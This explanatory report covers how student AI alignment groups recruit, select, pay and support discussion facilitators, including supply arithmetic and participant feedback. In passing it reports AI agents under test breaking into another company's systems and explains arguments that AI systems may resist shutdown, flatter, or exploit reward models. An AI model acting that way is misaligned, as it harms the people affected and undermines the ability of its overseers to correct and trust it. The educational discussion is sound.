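# Recruiting, training and supporting discussion facilitators in student AI alignment groups

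## What does a facilitator do in a student alignment group?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. The term also refers to research on that problem. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can learn something its developers didn't intend. Some researchers expect such failures to become dangerous as AI systems grow more capable.

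A student alignment group is a student-run university society that teaches and discusses AI alignment. Many of these groups call themselves "AI safety" groups, a broader term that also covers misuse and public policy. They usually offer newcomers an introductory fellowship, which is a beginner course of about eight weekly readings and discussions. The word "fellowship" here doesn't imply a salary or post. The group divides participants into cohorts, usually of five to ten people, and each cohort meets every week with the same facilitator. The facilitator leads the discussion but doesn't lecture or grade. The facilitator is usually another student, and may have finished the same course only a term earlier.

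The arrangements at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are fairly typical. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page, the autumn 2026 course runs for eight weeks from the week of 28 September. Sections of about ten meet with two facilitators in the group's office, where dinner is free, and participants have no work between meetings. The course covers the current pace of AI development, evidence that AI systems already misbehave, technical proposals for preventing this, policy, and careers. In summer the group teaches the course online, with one facilitator for about six participants.

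### An ordinary week

A facilitator might start preparing a day or two before the weekly meeting by doing the readings, a few papers and blog posts that take perhaps two hours. Some of these may be new to the facilitator. Fifteen facilitators were surveyed at the end of a large 2021 online course from which many campus fellowships developed. On average, they had read about two thirds of the core readings before the course began, and they spent 2.6 hours a week on the course outside the sessions. Facilitators spend part of that time on the session plan, a timed list of activities and questions for one meeting. For a week on how a system might learn the wrong goal, the plan might open with a question everybody can answer, such as "When did you last see people follow a rule to the letter but defeat its purpose?", and leave harder questions for later.

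The meeting lasts an hour to an hour and a half. Facilitators from 2021 advised their successors to leave a few minutes for ordinary conversation at the start and to ask participants what they wanted from the session. Some gave the cohort ten minutes to read the prepared questions, add their own and vote for the ones they most wanted to discuss. During the discussion, the facilitator asks participants who repeat an argument in the author's vocabulary to put it in plain words, judges whether to let a tangent run, and decides whether to draw in someone who has been silent for half an hour. Of the 83 participants who answered the 2021 survey, about 83% felt comfortable contributing and about 11% only "kind of" did. Those who held back mentioned knowing less than their peers, being more junior, having no strong opinion on the week's topic, or struggling with the language, and a facilitator can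 help with most of these.

Much of what a facilitator does depends on whether participants have done the reading. *AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the opinions of organisers from 13 university groups, recommends that participants read printed copies during the session, because many do not read carefully at home. Organisers at a workshop voted nine to two for in-session reading, although a large share of groups, perhaps most, still set the reading in advance. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative is considering moving readings back into the session because participants in its 2025–26 fellowships often had not done them. When participants read at home, half the group may arrive ready to argue while the other half needs a summary first. An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires, commenting on the guide, described splitting the group at the start of each session so that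 those who had read could go straight to the open questions while the others heard a short account of the material.

On Thursday the facilitator writes to anyone who was absent, sends a link that answers a question left over from the evening, and tells the organisers if the cohort is shrinking. At Georgia Tech in 2025–26, technical cohorts finished at about half their starting size and policy cohorts at about 85%. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative considers five or six people the best size for a discussion, so it has concluded that a technical cohort should start with ten to twelve. It also plans a coffee shop outing with no agenda between the second and third sessions.

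Follow-up also helps the groups find participants who might go on to work in the field. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative describes its introductory fellowships as the way it finds talented and dedicated members. Its leaders hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with newcomers, partly to offer career advice. A facilitator who notices that someone is unusually good will probably pass on their name. The facilitator is then both helping a cohort weigh an argument and looking for people it has persuaded. These jobs can conflict, most obviously when the best member of the cohort is sceptical of the argument.

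### Lecturers, teaching assistants and organisers

One of the 2021 facilitators described the aim of the role as helping participants form coherent thoughts of their own. A facilitator does not have a lecturer's authority to explain a body of knowledge and decide what counts as having learned it. The participants have read the same material as the facilitator, and they take no exam. A facilitator who talks for most of the session is not doing the job, even if the talk is good.

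Teaching assistants are closer in age and status, but they typically work on exercises with a known answer, and often mark them. MIT AI Alignment has facilitators lead its introductory discussions and hires teaching assistants for ARENA, a programming course in which participants build and study machine-learning models. A teaching assistant can help a participant find the fault in code that will not run, while a facilitator may talk with a participant who doubts that an AI system could come to resist correction and still not resolve the doubt.

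An organiser runs the group, handling admissions, rooms, money, publicity and the recruitment of facilitators. Georgia Tech describes a ten-member executive board behind a fellowship that takes in more than 70 students each semester, and a board that size can assign finances to one person and discussions to another. In a new group, the same student often does everything. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, list this among the reasons students hesitate to start a group, since founding one means having to "trust your own knowledge enough to lead, usually with no one beside you." The formal requirements for organisers are modest. Topaz's late 2025 call for applications to Pathfinder, a support programme for organisers, asked for enough knowledge to explain the main concerns about AI risk to a beginner. Leading the same ten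 people through eight weeks of discussion can require much more.

### Where the role came from

In November 2020, the only regular activity on AI safety in Cambridge, England, was a reading group that discussed a paper or blog post. Newcomers, including keen ones, drifted away after a meeting or two because they couldn't tell whether they needed to know machine learning and lacked the context that the readings assumed. The regulars had large, random gaps in their own knowledge, and the best-informed got little from a meeting unless the right people came.

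EA Cambridge, the local group of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money), discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who offered to put together a curriculum that would cover the subject in order. EA Cambridge drew on the format of the discussion seminars, called fellowships, that effective altruism groups already ran.

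The first round ran from January to March 2021. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, each led a cohort of five for seven weeks. All ten participants led local AI safety groups in different countries, and EA Cambridge intended them to facilitate later rounds. The first course of this kind was therefore partly training for facilitators, who could watch researchers lead discussions. A student who takes over a campus cohort today is more likely to have learned to facilitate from another student than from a researcher.

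The second round, in summer 2021, was open to all. The organisers expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, who ranged from computer science undergraduates to people with doctorates in machine learning. Five facilitators led two cohorts each, which kept the cohorts at about five people. The number of places depended partly on the supply of facilitators, which the organisers expected to be the bottleneck in the next round as well. A few cohorts dwindled to nothing while others thrived, so the organisers decided to choose facilitators more carefully, train them better and match cohorts more closely. They also offered their materials to anyone who wanted to run the course locally. By spring 2022, at least nine university groups had done so, including those at Oxford, Stanford and MIT.

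### How common the courses are in 2026

By November 2022 one organiser knew of about 30 university groups with substantial AI safety activities. *AI safety university organizing* later put the number at about 70. The most recent count, from July 2026, covers only the top 100 universities in the United States. Chin and Rodskog, who were launching a project to start more groups, used their own data and found groups at 37 of these universities, counting each group whether or not it runs a course every term. Nobody seems to have published a worldwide total for 2026. Kairos (2026), which runs Pathfinder, reports that the programme has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. In autumn 2025 Kairos was supporting organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries, a count that leaves out groups that never applied to it.

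These courses are familiar at well-known American universities but still absent from most of the top 100. Where they exist, they often have more applicants than places, and each additional cohort needs someone to lead it. Yale's alignment group admitted 25 students in autumn 2025 from a far larger number of applicants, according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative accepted about 170 of some 360 applications to its technical and policy fellowships in the 2025–26 academic year, and its organisers believe they turned away several strong applicants in the autumn because they lacked capacity. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, advertised introductory fellowships in both AI safety and AI policy for autumn 2026.

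### Why the subject is hard to facilitate

Alignment has no standard textbook for facilitators to rely on, so courses use curated lists of papers and posts. *AI safety university organizing* calls the field "largely pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on its standard problems and methods. Most organisers consulted for the guide thought the lists published by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, were a strong starting point, but they split almost evenly on whether groups should leave them largely unchanged. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative is now moving its curriculum away from detailed technical papers and towards strategy and the basic case for working on AI safety. Facilitators at different universities may therefore have studied quite different material.

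The ideas are also easy to misunderstand. After seven weeks, participants in the 2021 course were often still confused about the difference between outer alignment (specifying the right objective for a system) and inner alignment (getting the trained system to adopt it). A facilitator who took such a course last term may share the confusion without knowing it.

A facilitator also cannot settle an argument by appealing to the experts, because the experts disagree about the basic claims. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton warns that advanced AI could end humanity, while LeCun has dismissed that fear. Facilitators and participants can disagree just as widely. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes how its writer began with the belief that AI had a double-digit percentage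 chance of causing extinction within a decade, and was surprised and confused when participants did not come to agree. A facilitator with that belief has to lead the discussion in a way that leaves participants free to reach a different conclusion.

Facilitators may also have to explain events more recent than the readings. MIT's autumn course began in the week of 28 September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes how, on the 29th, six companies signed voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside assessment of their safety practices. The Center for AI Safety thought that the commitments went little further than what leading companies had already promised, but that a clause on regular meetings between them might prove important. Any reading on AI policy chosen before the course opened was out of date by its second day, and a facilitator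 would have had to explain a document whose significance was still unclear to people who follow the subject professionally. Participants are likely to ask about such events, since Kairos reports that many recent applicants to its programmes trace their interest to events of 2026, such as the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

Participants may also know more than the facilitator, at least about machine learning. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative admitted about 58 people to its technical fellowship in autumn 2025, including 18 undergraduates, 18 master's students, 9 doctoral students and 13 people who were not students. At Harvard, past participants have included postdoctoral researchers, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* page.

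### Content knowledge and facilitation skill

A facilitator can bring both content knowledge and facilitation skill to a discussion. Content knowledge is what the facilitator knows about alignment and machine learning, including work beyond the assigned readings. Facilitation skill is the ability to ask questions, share out speaking time and draw out reasoning, whatever the subject. The advice that facilitators left for their successors in 2021 covered both, and included becoming very familiar with the field's articles and blog posts and bringing the discussion back when it wanders.

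Suppose a participant asks why people could not switch off an AI system that misbehaved. A facilitator who knows the subject can explain researchers' argument that a system pursuing almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once it has stopped running. They can also say what the argument assumes about the system and point to experiments that bear on it. A facilitator who is skilled at leading discussion but knows little about the subject can still help, for example by asking the participant who would notice the misbehaviour and how quickly, inviting someone else to take the system's side, and making sure that the quiet member who studies computer security gets to speak. But this facilitator may not notice if the group talks itself into a plain mistake.

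A facilitator can also fail in the opposite way. A well-read doctoral student might answer the question fully and correctly in six minutes, so that nobody else has to think about it. Some people have both knowledge and facilitation skill, but organisers often have to settle for student volunteers who have more of one than the other.

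## Who becomes a facilitator, and how are they chosen?

The first facilitator in a new group is often its founder, whether or not they feel ready. In Christchurch, New Zealand, a student helped set up an eight-week course that drew about nine people a week, most of them studying computer science. Nobody had selected the student to facilitate. In *I made an AI safety fellowship what I wish I knew*, the student admits they didn't feel ready and estimates that the course took about 150 hours of work. A second facilitator had agreed to join for the next semester.

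### Where facilitators come from

Once a group has taught its course, it can recruit facilitators from the people who completed it. Those who lead a cohort soon after taking the course are near-peer facilitators, only slightly ahead of the participants. They have done the readings recently, already know the organisers, and are probably free when other students are. EA Cambridge planned to rely on course graduates from its first round onwards.

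At MIT the route from participant to facilitator is longer. MIT AI Alignment chooses its facilitators from its leading members, and applicants for membership must have completed the introductory fellowship or have equivalent experience, such as earlier safety research. The executive board reviews each application, which takes about an hour to complete and has technical and non-technical parts. Members get a workspace, computing resources and weekly discussions of current research. Someone who finishes the fellowship in autumn could join, do some research and later lead a section, but probably not the following spring.

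Graduate students may know more about machine learning, though not necessarily about alignment. Organisers from 13 university groups agreed that graduate students were generally hard to attract, especially for groups that had none already. Some organisers thought the best way to attract them was to offer a position with some responsibility, such as running a fellowship or reading group, since a doctoral student may have little reason to sit through a beginner course.

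Some groups bring in researchers as guests. One eight-week student programme planned to include PhD students among its guest facilitators (*AI, AGI, AI Safety*, the programme's opening session plan). A guest can lead the week on their own speciality very well, but they don't know which participant has hardly spoken for a month, so somebody who attends every week still has to look after the cohort.

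No published count seems to show how many campus facilitators come from each of these sources. The closest is a dated breakdown of the 28 people who facilitated the summer 2021 Cambridge course, an international online programme. It was the field's first large course and could recruit facilitators from anywhere in the world. Even so, the organisers classed 11 of the 28, about four in ten, as computer science undergraduates. They classed 13 as having machine learning skills but no PhD, 3 as having a PhD in machine learning and 1 as a machine learning professional, and warned that these categories were rough. Three of the 28 concentrated on policy and the rest on technical research. All had read about AI safety before, to varying degrees, but their experience of leading discussions ranged from none to a great deal.

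### What programmes require

MIT AI Alignment says that its facilitators have experience in AI safety research. Northwestern University's group asked for much less in *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship*, where it invited anyone who was comfortable with the syllabus and interested in facilitating to get in touch. Students who had just finished the Northwestern course could meet that requirement, but very few of them would have the research experience that MIT's group describes.

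The large online courses recruit from a wider pool and have different requirements. The facilitator terms for BlueDot Impact's courses, formerly called AI Safety Fundamentals, were still online in October 2025. They required familiarity with the curriculum and previous work in a relevant area, such as machine learning research, public policy or corporate governance. Facilitators also had to be fluent in English and have good equipment for video calls. Understanding AI safety beyond the curriculum was an advantage but not a requirement, so an engineer who had built machine learning systems for a bank and read the course materials would apparently have qualified.

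BlueDot has since become stricter. BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*, a notice on a New Zealand job board in April 2026, makes knowledge "that goes well beyond our curriculum" a core requirement and rules out people with no direct experience in AI safety or governance. The engineer from the bank would no longer qualify, but a student organiser might, because BlueDot counts fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) as relevant experience alongside research and governance. It also looks for public writing on the subject and for people whose opinions others seek out. By July 2026, BlueDot was telling prospective participants that "a domain expert" would lead their group of about eight.

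The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, is more open to students. It asks facilitators of its online course, AI Safety, Ethics and Society, to have significant previous engagement with AI safety, which can come from work, research or membership of a professional or student group. Teaching experience is helpful but not essential. Someone who finished a campus fellowship and then spent a year helping to run the group could reasonably apply.

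Research experience shows that a person has worked on at least one problem in depth, but a facilitator spends most of the course on other problems. Someone familiar with the syllabus knows the right topics, but possibly not in depth. Neither requirement is much evidence that the person can get eight people talking, and only BlueDot, in its newer terms, also makes the ability to lead a discussion a core requirement.

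### A few strong facilitators or many adequate ones

In autumn 2022, the student groups at Harvard and MIT made the best-known attempt to use only strong facilitators. They enrolled about 130 people in 13 sections of a joint introductory fellowship. According to the organisers' account, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, all but one of the facilitators for their reading groups had done research on the group's topic. Most were PhD students, and some were full-time researchers. The organisers had confirmed most of them over the summer, before the term got busy, and thought this partly explained why they found such good people. They believed these facilitators improved the teaching and discussions and made the programme look professional.

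That judgement is plausible, but the organisers had no sections with weaker facilitators for comparison. They also made many other improvements at the same time, including serving food, printing the readings and setting aside time to read during the meeting. Only about 60 of the 130 participants were still attending when the organisers wrote their account. Attrition was higher at MIT, where the organisers suspected that a late start, the lack of an office and a local dislike of reading groups were to blame. A reader from Stanford wondered whether sections of ten were too big. Attrition was heavy even with facilitators who had research experience, though it might have been worse without them.

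Sam Marks organised the 2022 fellowship at the Harvard group, then known as HAIST. In the group's advice to other groups, he guessed that they should run fewer sections, with better facilitators, than they would by default. He thought facilitators most need to understand how the parts of the curriculum fit together and connect with current research. Someone can have that understanding without having published anything, and some researchers lack it outside their own speciality. HAIST admitted that it could insist on research experience only because it had so many members to choose from.

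The high bar for facilitators also limited what members could do in the group. One of the Harvard and MIT organisers, replying to a question about the 2022 programme, said that most full members did not meet the bar and were too busy for the group's research programme, which left them with a weekly reading meeting and the retreats at the end of the semester. The question came from an organiser at the University of Southern California, who said that nobody in the new group there had research experience like that of Harvard's and MIT's PhD students. A younger group that applied the same standard might have no facilitators and be unable to run the course.

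Some groups worry instead about finding enough facilitators. Northwestern's organisers, who had two facilitators for spring 2025, called experienced facilitators "a real bottleneck" on admitting more people. The Center for AI Safety likewise says that it can expand its course only as it recruits additional excellent facilitators. The Christchurch course is the clearest case for accepting somebody adequate, because it would not have existed without a student who was unready. Its founder advises others to start anyway, saying that participants appreciate the effort and forgive mistakes. But the founder's course survived, and students who started too early and gave up are less likely to publish advice.

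Suppose a group has two facilitators with research experience and three recent graduates who would also like to lead. With eight participants per cohort, a strict policy that accepts only the experienced facilitators offers 16 places, and a lenient one that accepts all five offers 40. The choice depends heavily on what the other 24 applicants would do under the strict policy. Some might take BlueDot's free online course, where a specialist leads the discussion, and lose little except the company of people on their own campus. Others would never apply for it, so their alternative to a facilitator who knows the readings fairly well is no course at all. The risk of the lenient policy is that a capable newcomer meets a facilitator who cannot defend or criticise the arguments and concludes that the field has nothing better to offer. How often that happens depends on how much difference a facilitator's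 knowledge makes.

A group can make the choice of facilitators easier by matching them carefully with participants. In 2021 the Cambridge organisers ranked participants and facilitators by their estimated knowledge of AI safety, their machine learning expertise and their career stage. They then put participants into sets of 15, gave each set three facilitators of similar rank, and used a scheduling program to divide it into three cohorts. Facilitators generally agreed that participants in a cohort should have similar expertise. This method makes an undergraduate facilitator less likely to have to lead a cohort of doctoral students. However, the organisers must rank people correctly, because a participant in the wrong cohort may be stuck there for eight weeks. Organisers of similar fellowships in effective altruism groups have found it hard to identify the most promising participants from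 a form and perhaps one half-hour conversation.

### The arithmetic of supply

A group that recruits from its own graduates has to replace its facilitators as they leave university or lose interest. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the entry requirement matters.

Let each cohort have one facilitator and *k* participants. A fraction *c* of the participants complete the course, and a fraction *f* of those who complete it are both suitable and willing to facilitate. Each new facilitator serves for *T* terms. One cohort then produces *k·c* graduates, of whom *k·c·f* become facilitators, and between them they can lead *k·c·f·T* later cohorts. The group can sustain its number of cohorts without outside help if

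*k·c·f·T* ≥ 1.

A cohort of eight participants (*k*) with a completion rate of 0.6 (*c*) produces 4.8 graduates on average. If 15% of them (*f*) are suitable and willing to facilitate, that makes 0.72 new facilitators, who can lead 1.44 later cohorts if each serves two terms (*T*). The group could then grow for as long as it had enough applicants. If it also required research experience and only 5% of graduates qualified, the new facilitators could lead only 0.48 later cohorts, and the group would have to find slightly more than half of its facilitators elsewhere or shrink. With these values of *k*, *c* and *T*, the group can maintain its size without outside facilitators when *f* is about 10%.

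AI Safety Collab, which helps local groups run courses together, reported in 2025 that 63% of participants had completed its earlier rounds. At Georgia Tech, technical cohorts kept about half their members and policy cohorts about 85%. With those Georgia Tech figures, the formula gives break-even values for *f* of 12.5% and about 7%, so a course that keeps more of its participants can be more selective about its facilitators. However, programmes define completion differently, and no source seems to give a figure for *f*, on which the argument about standards depends. An organiser could estimate it by asking last term's graduates whether they would lead a cohort and judging how many of the volunteers are ready.

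The number of terms a facilitator serves depends partly on whom the group admits. A student who takes the course in the autumn of their final year can facilitate only in the spring, and with *T* at 1 the result in the lenient version of the example falls from 1.44 to 0.72. First-year students have much longer to facilitate, but they are less likely to have research experience. Many of the master's students in Georgia Tech's technical fellowship will leave before they can facilitate more than once or twice.

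A small group can also have enough new facilitators on average and still collapse when one person graduates. If five people finish a group's only cohort each term, and each has an independent 15% chance of becoming a facilitator, the chance that none of them does is about 44%. The chance of this happening two terms in a row, which would leave the group with nobody, is roughly one in five. In a group with five cohorts, about 25 people finish each term, and the chance that none becomes a facilitator is under 2%.

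Putting two facilitators in each section, as MIT does in term time, halves the number of participants per facilitator. With ten participants and two facilitators, *k* is effectively 5, so *f* would have to be about 17% to break even at the same completion rate and length of service. MIT can staff sections this way because it draws on a large membership.

A group can also ask each facilitator to lead more cohorts. If everybody leads two, the strict version of the example rises from 0.48 to 0.96, almost enough. Five of the 28 facilitators did this in 2021. In 2024, BlueDot Impact advertised for people to lead five to ten cohorts each, working 15 to 30 hours a week for 16 weeks (*AI Governance Teaching Fellow*). This can give many participants a strong facilitator, but the workload is closer to a job than to a student activity.

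Groups can also share facilitators. In summer 2025, AI Safety Collab let local groups contribute facilitators to a common pool, and the organisers promised to do their best to help groups that had none. Ideally, each group would supply enough facilitators for its own participants. The pool helps most when one university has more facilitators than it needs, which is unlikely if every group selects them as strictly as Harvard did.

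### Choosing among applicants

Many groups will not have enough volunteers to need a selection process. HAIST sent an informal message asking people it already knew to facilitate. This is quick, and organisers who have watched someone in discussions for a term know more about them than an application form would show. But it tends to miss capable people outside the organisers' circle, such as a doctoral student who has never attended a social event.

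Programmes that take applications from strangers can easily ask unhelpful questions. BlueDot, for example, used to ask prospective facilitators how much of the course content they were "familiar with", hoping to screen out people who knew very little. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the question confused everyone BlueDot interviewed about it. The answers also did little to help evaluate applicants, and BlueDot deleted the question.

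The problem is probably that applicants interpret "familiar" differently. One may take it to mean having heard of scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Another may take it to mean having read the assigned paper, and a third having used the methods. The most careful applicant could then give the lowest answer. A near-peer who has misunderstood a topic will also sincerely report being familiar with it. When the 2021 organisers surveyed facilitators after the course, they asked a more concrete question, which was what percentage of the readings they had done beforehand. The average for the optional further readings was 38%. This question has a definite answer, though a facilitator could have done the readings without understanding them.

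Watching applicants lead a discussion tests the work more directly. For its better-paid and more demanding role of teaching fellow, BlueDot used a written application that took less than 20 minutes, followed by a half-hour interview. According to BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*, the applicant hosted a practice session while the interviewers played participants. An interviewer can talk too much, or raise a mistaken objection to see whether the applicant notices, so the exercise can test both facilitation skill and content knowledge. The Center for AI Safety also interviews applicants for half an hour, after a form that takes another half-hour. Neither organisation appears to have published data on whether people who do well in the interview lead better cohorts.

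Even a well-chosen facilitator may become ill or take on too much. After some cohorts dwindled in 2021, the Cambridge organisers considered recruiting backup facilitators who would agree in advance to step in. They also rewrote the application form to ask much more explicitly about earlier experience.

### Pay

In the Cambridge programme's third round, in early 2022, facilitators could take a stipend of £800 or donate it. The organisers wanted people with the right knowledge to be able to take part whatever their finances. Under the AI Safety Fundamentals name, BlueDot later paid £1,180 for facilitating one group: £80 for each training session and each discussion unit, and £60 for the icebreaker and each of four project meetings.

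That rate was still online in October 2025 but has apparently lapsed. BlueDot's newer notice offers $250 a session, and its courses are now shorter, at five or six sessions. The table's totals for these newer terms are the rate multiplied by the number of sessions.

| Terms | One group | Each further group | Expected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online in October 2025 | £1,180 | £940 | About 5 hours a week for 14 weeks |
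| BlueDot Impact, on a job board in April 2026 | $1,250 or $1,500 | $750 or $900 | About 5 hours for each of 5 or 6 sessions |
| AI Safety, Ethics and Society, for the round starting in November 2025 | $1,500 | $500 | About 5 hours a week for 12 weeks |

The totals are similar, but the hourly rates differ considerably. BlueDot's newer terms come to $50 an hour, while the Center for AI Safety's stipend comes to about $25 an hour for one group. Under its older terms, BlueDot estimated £27 to £40 an hour based on earlier facilitators' reports of their workload, but a facilitator who spent the advertised five hours on a discussion week would have earned £16 an hour. That lower rate fits a newcomer who has to reread everything, as most near-peers do.

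Student groups rarely publish what they pay facilitators. HAIST paid all of its facilitators and describes the pay as generous, but did not publish the amount. *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* says that groups can apply for money for expenses such as food, computing and speakers. Graduate students can also apply for a stipend for the time they spend on the group, but undergraduates are offered no equivalent. The stipend is for organisers, so the group would have to find the money to pay a student who only facilitates. Kairos, which runs Pathfinder, says that it has distributed more than $1.4 million in grants to university groups, but does not say how much of this reached facilitators.

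In most groups, undergraduate facilitators are therefore probably volunteers. Facilitators in 2021 spent about four hours a week on the course, including the session. A student with a comfortable allowance can volunteer that time for a term, but one who works evenings in a shop, and may be just as good at leading a discussion, would have to give up wages. If groups choose only among people who can afford to volunteer, they lower *f* for a reason unrelated to ability. Groups that don't pay facilitators may also lose their best-informed members to the online courses, since a doctoral student with research experience could earn $1,500 from BlueDot for leading six sessions from home.

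Paying facilitators does not remove every barrier. The Center for AI Safety pays its stipend after the course, as BlueDot did under its older terms, which does little for someone who needs the money during the course. It also cannot pay people in sanctioned countries or in countries that restrict foreign non-profit activity, for which it gives China and India as examples, so facilitators there could do the same twelve weeks of work and receive nothing. Money might also attract applicants with little interest in the subject. BlueDot tries to prevent this by warning off anyone who sees facilitation as "low-effort passive income".

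A group with no money for stipends can make the role easier to accept by reducing the work involved. HAIST's organisers booked the rooms, collected the food and printed the readings, so facilitators had little to do beyond leading the discussion. They allowed about an hour and a half of organiser time per section each week. If a group's organiser is also its only facilitator, that person has to do these tasks as well.

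## What do participants gain from a knowledgeable or skilled facilitator?

Whether a group should insist on strong facilitators depends on how much participants gain from them. A good facilitator might improve participants' understanding of alignment, their confidence, their attendance or their career plans. Courses have recorded attendance and asked participants about their confidence and career plans, but have rarely tested their understanding. No course seems to have published a comparison of any of these outcomes between cohorts with stronger and weaker facilitators. The facilitator's effect on them therefore has to be inferred, mostly from what participants report.

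### What participants praise

The most detailed reports come from interviews about the June 2024 AI Alignment course run by BlueDot Impact, in which five to eight people met online with a facilitator, usually weekly. Participants valued facilitators who knew the subject very well and could suggest papers relevant to a discussion or project. They also liked facilitators who summarised people's points clearly, gave everyone time to think, and put questions to those who had not spoken for a while. Good facilitators let a discussion run over a little when it was going well and ended it early when it was not.

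Some of what participants praised takes both knowledge and skill. One example was a facilitator who agreed that AI companies were making a certain claim and then asked whether it was true. A facilitator who doesn't know the evidence will find it hard to judge the answer. In advice published by BlueDot Impact, an experienced facilitator recommends that new facilitators write out their own answers to the exercises before each session, because comparing these with participants' answers makes it easier to challenge participants constructively. The advice comes from one person's practice, mainly in biosecurity courses.

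BlueDot also surveyed participants at the end of its March 2024 course, asking what they had found most valuable. Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 63% of responses mentioned the resources and exercises, 50% the group discussions, 24% other participants, and 20% knowledgeable and friendly facilitators. Responses could mention several things. Facilitators may have contributed to the discussions that participants praised, so the share of participants they helped was probably higher than 20%. The survey also grouped knowledge with friendliness, so it cannot show which mattered more. One respondent praised a facilitator who made people think through their own questions before answering them, which takes both knowledge and friendliness.

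Student groups have published less, but the Georgia Tech group's experience is similar. The group ran 16 introductory cohorts of six to eight people in 2024–25. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv advise other groups to choose facilitators for their knowledge of AI safety and their people skills, because participants called these the most useful traits. They do not explain how they asked participants or how many answered.

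Participants can judge fairly well whether a facilitator listened to them, but they are less able to judge whether an explanation was correct, since most of them are new to the subject. A facilitator who speaks fluently but is slightly wrong about everything could therefore receive excellent feedback.

### Understanding

The interviews suggest that a facilitator's knowledge matters most when the whole group is confused. BlueDot's participants used the discussions to clear up things they hadn't understood. Sometimes nobody else in the group knew the answer, and then the facilitator was the most useful person to ask. One participant found it very helpful to send the facilitator written questions before each session, and later regretted stopping when work became busier.

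Participants generally liked working in pairs, which kept them engaged for more of the session. Some found pairs less useful for very technical concepts, where it was possible that neither person knew the right answer. Suppose two participants explaining outer and inner alignment to each other both believe that outer alignment is about what a system does and inner alignment is about what it thinks. They agree quickly and return to the group satisfied. But outer alignment means specifying the right objective, and inner alignment means getting the system to adopt it. A facilitator who knows this can correct them, but only after hearing the mistake. With eight people in four pairs, a facilitator who visits every pair during a ten-minute exercise can spend at most two and a half minutes with each.

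The student who founded the Christchurch course takes a more relaxed view in *I made an AI safety fellowship*, telling new facilitators that they don't have to know everything, because they will learn from teaching and can draw on the group's combined knowledge. Relying on the group works well if someone has studied the topic, as a computer science student might have studied neural networks, but less well for ideas specific to alignment, which may be new to everyone.

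How much a facilitator needs to know also depends on the course. At the University of British Columbia, a computer science PhD student led a programming course based on ARENA. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, he says his background helped a lot with answering questions and giving broader context, but he thought someone who had completed the exercises and knew the programming tools well could also lead it. That standard is easier to apply to programming exercises, which a facilitator can complete and check, than to a discussion of whether advanced AI might deceive people.

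Participants can now also get explanations from AI models. Most of BlueDot's 2024 interviewees asked models to explain difficult papers in simpler language. The models sometimes made things up, especially when participants had not uploaded the paper, and participants realised this only in the session. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so participants may depend less on the facilitator for routine explanations than they did in 2024.

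BlueDot also made a small check of what people remembered. It asked interviewees to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their responses, about eight weeks after they had studied it. The answer BlueDot was looking for had four steps:

1. People compare different responses to the same prompt.
2. Many comparisons together give each response a score, much as the results of chess games give players a rating.
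3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these scores.
4. Developers train the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing the original model too much.

Most people gave an accurate but vague explanation. They remembered that people rate responses and that the model learns to produce more of the kind rated highly. They understood that this can encourage flattery, or answers that look right but are wrong. Some mentioned the reward model or the scores, but few could explain in detail how the ratings affect the model. Someone who has forgotten the reward model will find it hard to explain one of the method's main weaknesses, which is that a system can learn to exploit the reward model's errors and produce high-scoring responses that people would not prefer.

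A person with that level of understanding could probably open a discussion of the method, but might struggle if a participant asked how it worked. This matters for groups that recruit facilitators from last term's graduates. However, the check is weak evidence about how much facilitators teach. BlueDot did not report what the interviewees knew before the course, and some said they were recalling a diagram from the readings. The course has also changed since. *BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety* describes a six-unit course that participants can complete in six weeks or six days, and those who finish in six days may remember it differently.

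The 2021 Cambridge course gives a longer list of what participants found difficult. In the survey at the end, they often said that they were still confused about the following ideas:

- Mesa-optimisers are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal their developers trained them on.
- Iterated amplification is a proposal for supervising AI on tasks too hard for one person to check. A person splits the task into easier parts and uses copies of an AI system to help with them, and developers then train a new system to match the combined result. They repeat the process with the new system.
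- Debate is a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other, so that a person can judge a question they could not have answered alone.
- The difference between inner and outer alignment still confused BlueDot's interviewees three years later.

The last confusion persisted through a change of facilitators and several revisions of the curriculum, so it probably has more to do with the ideas than with a few weak facilitators. Participants in 2021 gave their facilitators an average rating of 8.4 out of 10, higher than the discussions (7.8), the readings (7.5) or the exercises (5.7), so they evidently liked their facilitators even though they were still confused about some of the course's main ideas. The survey also missed confusions that participants had not noticed, which a test might have found. The organisers' ideas for improving the next round included a survey of people's understanding.

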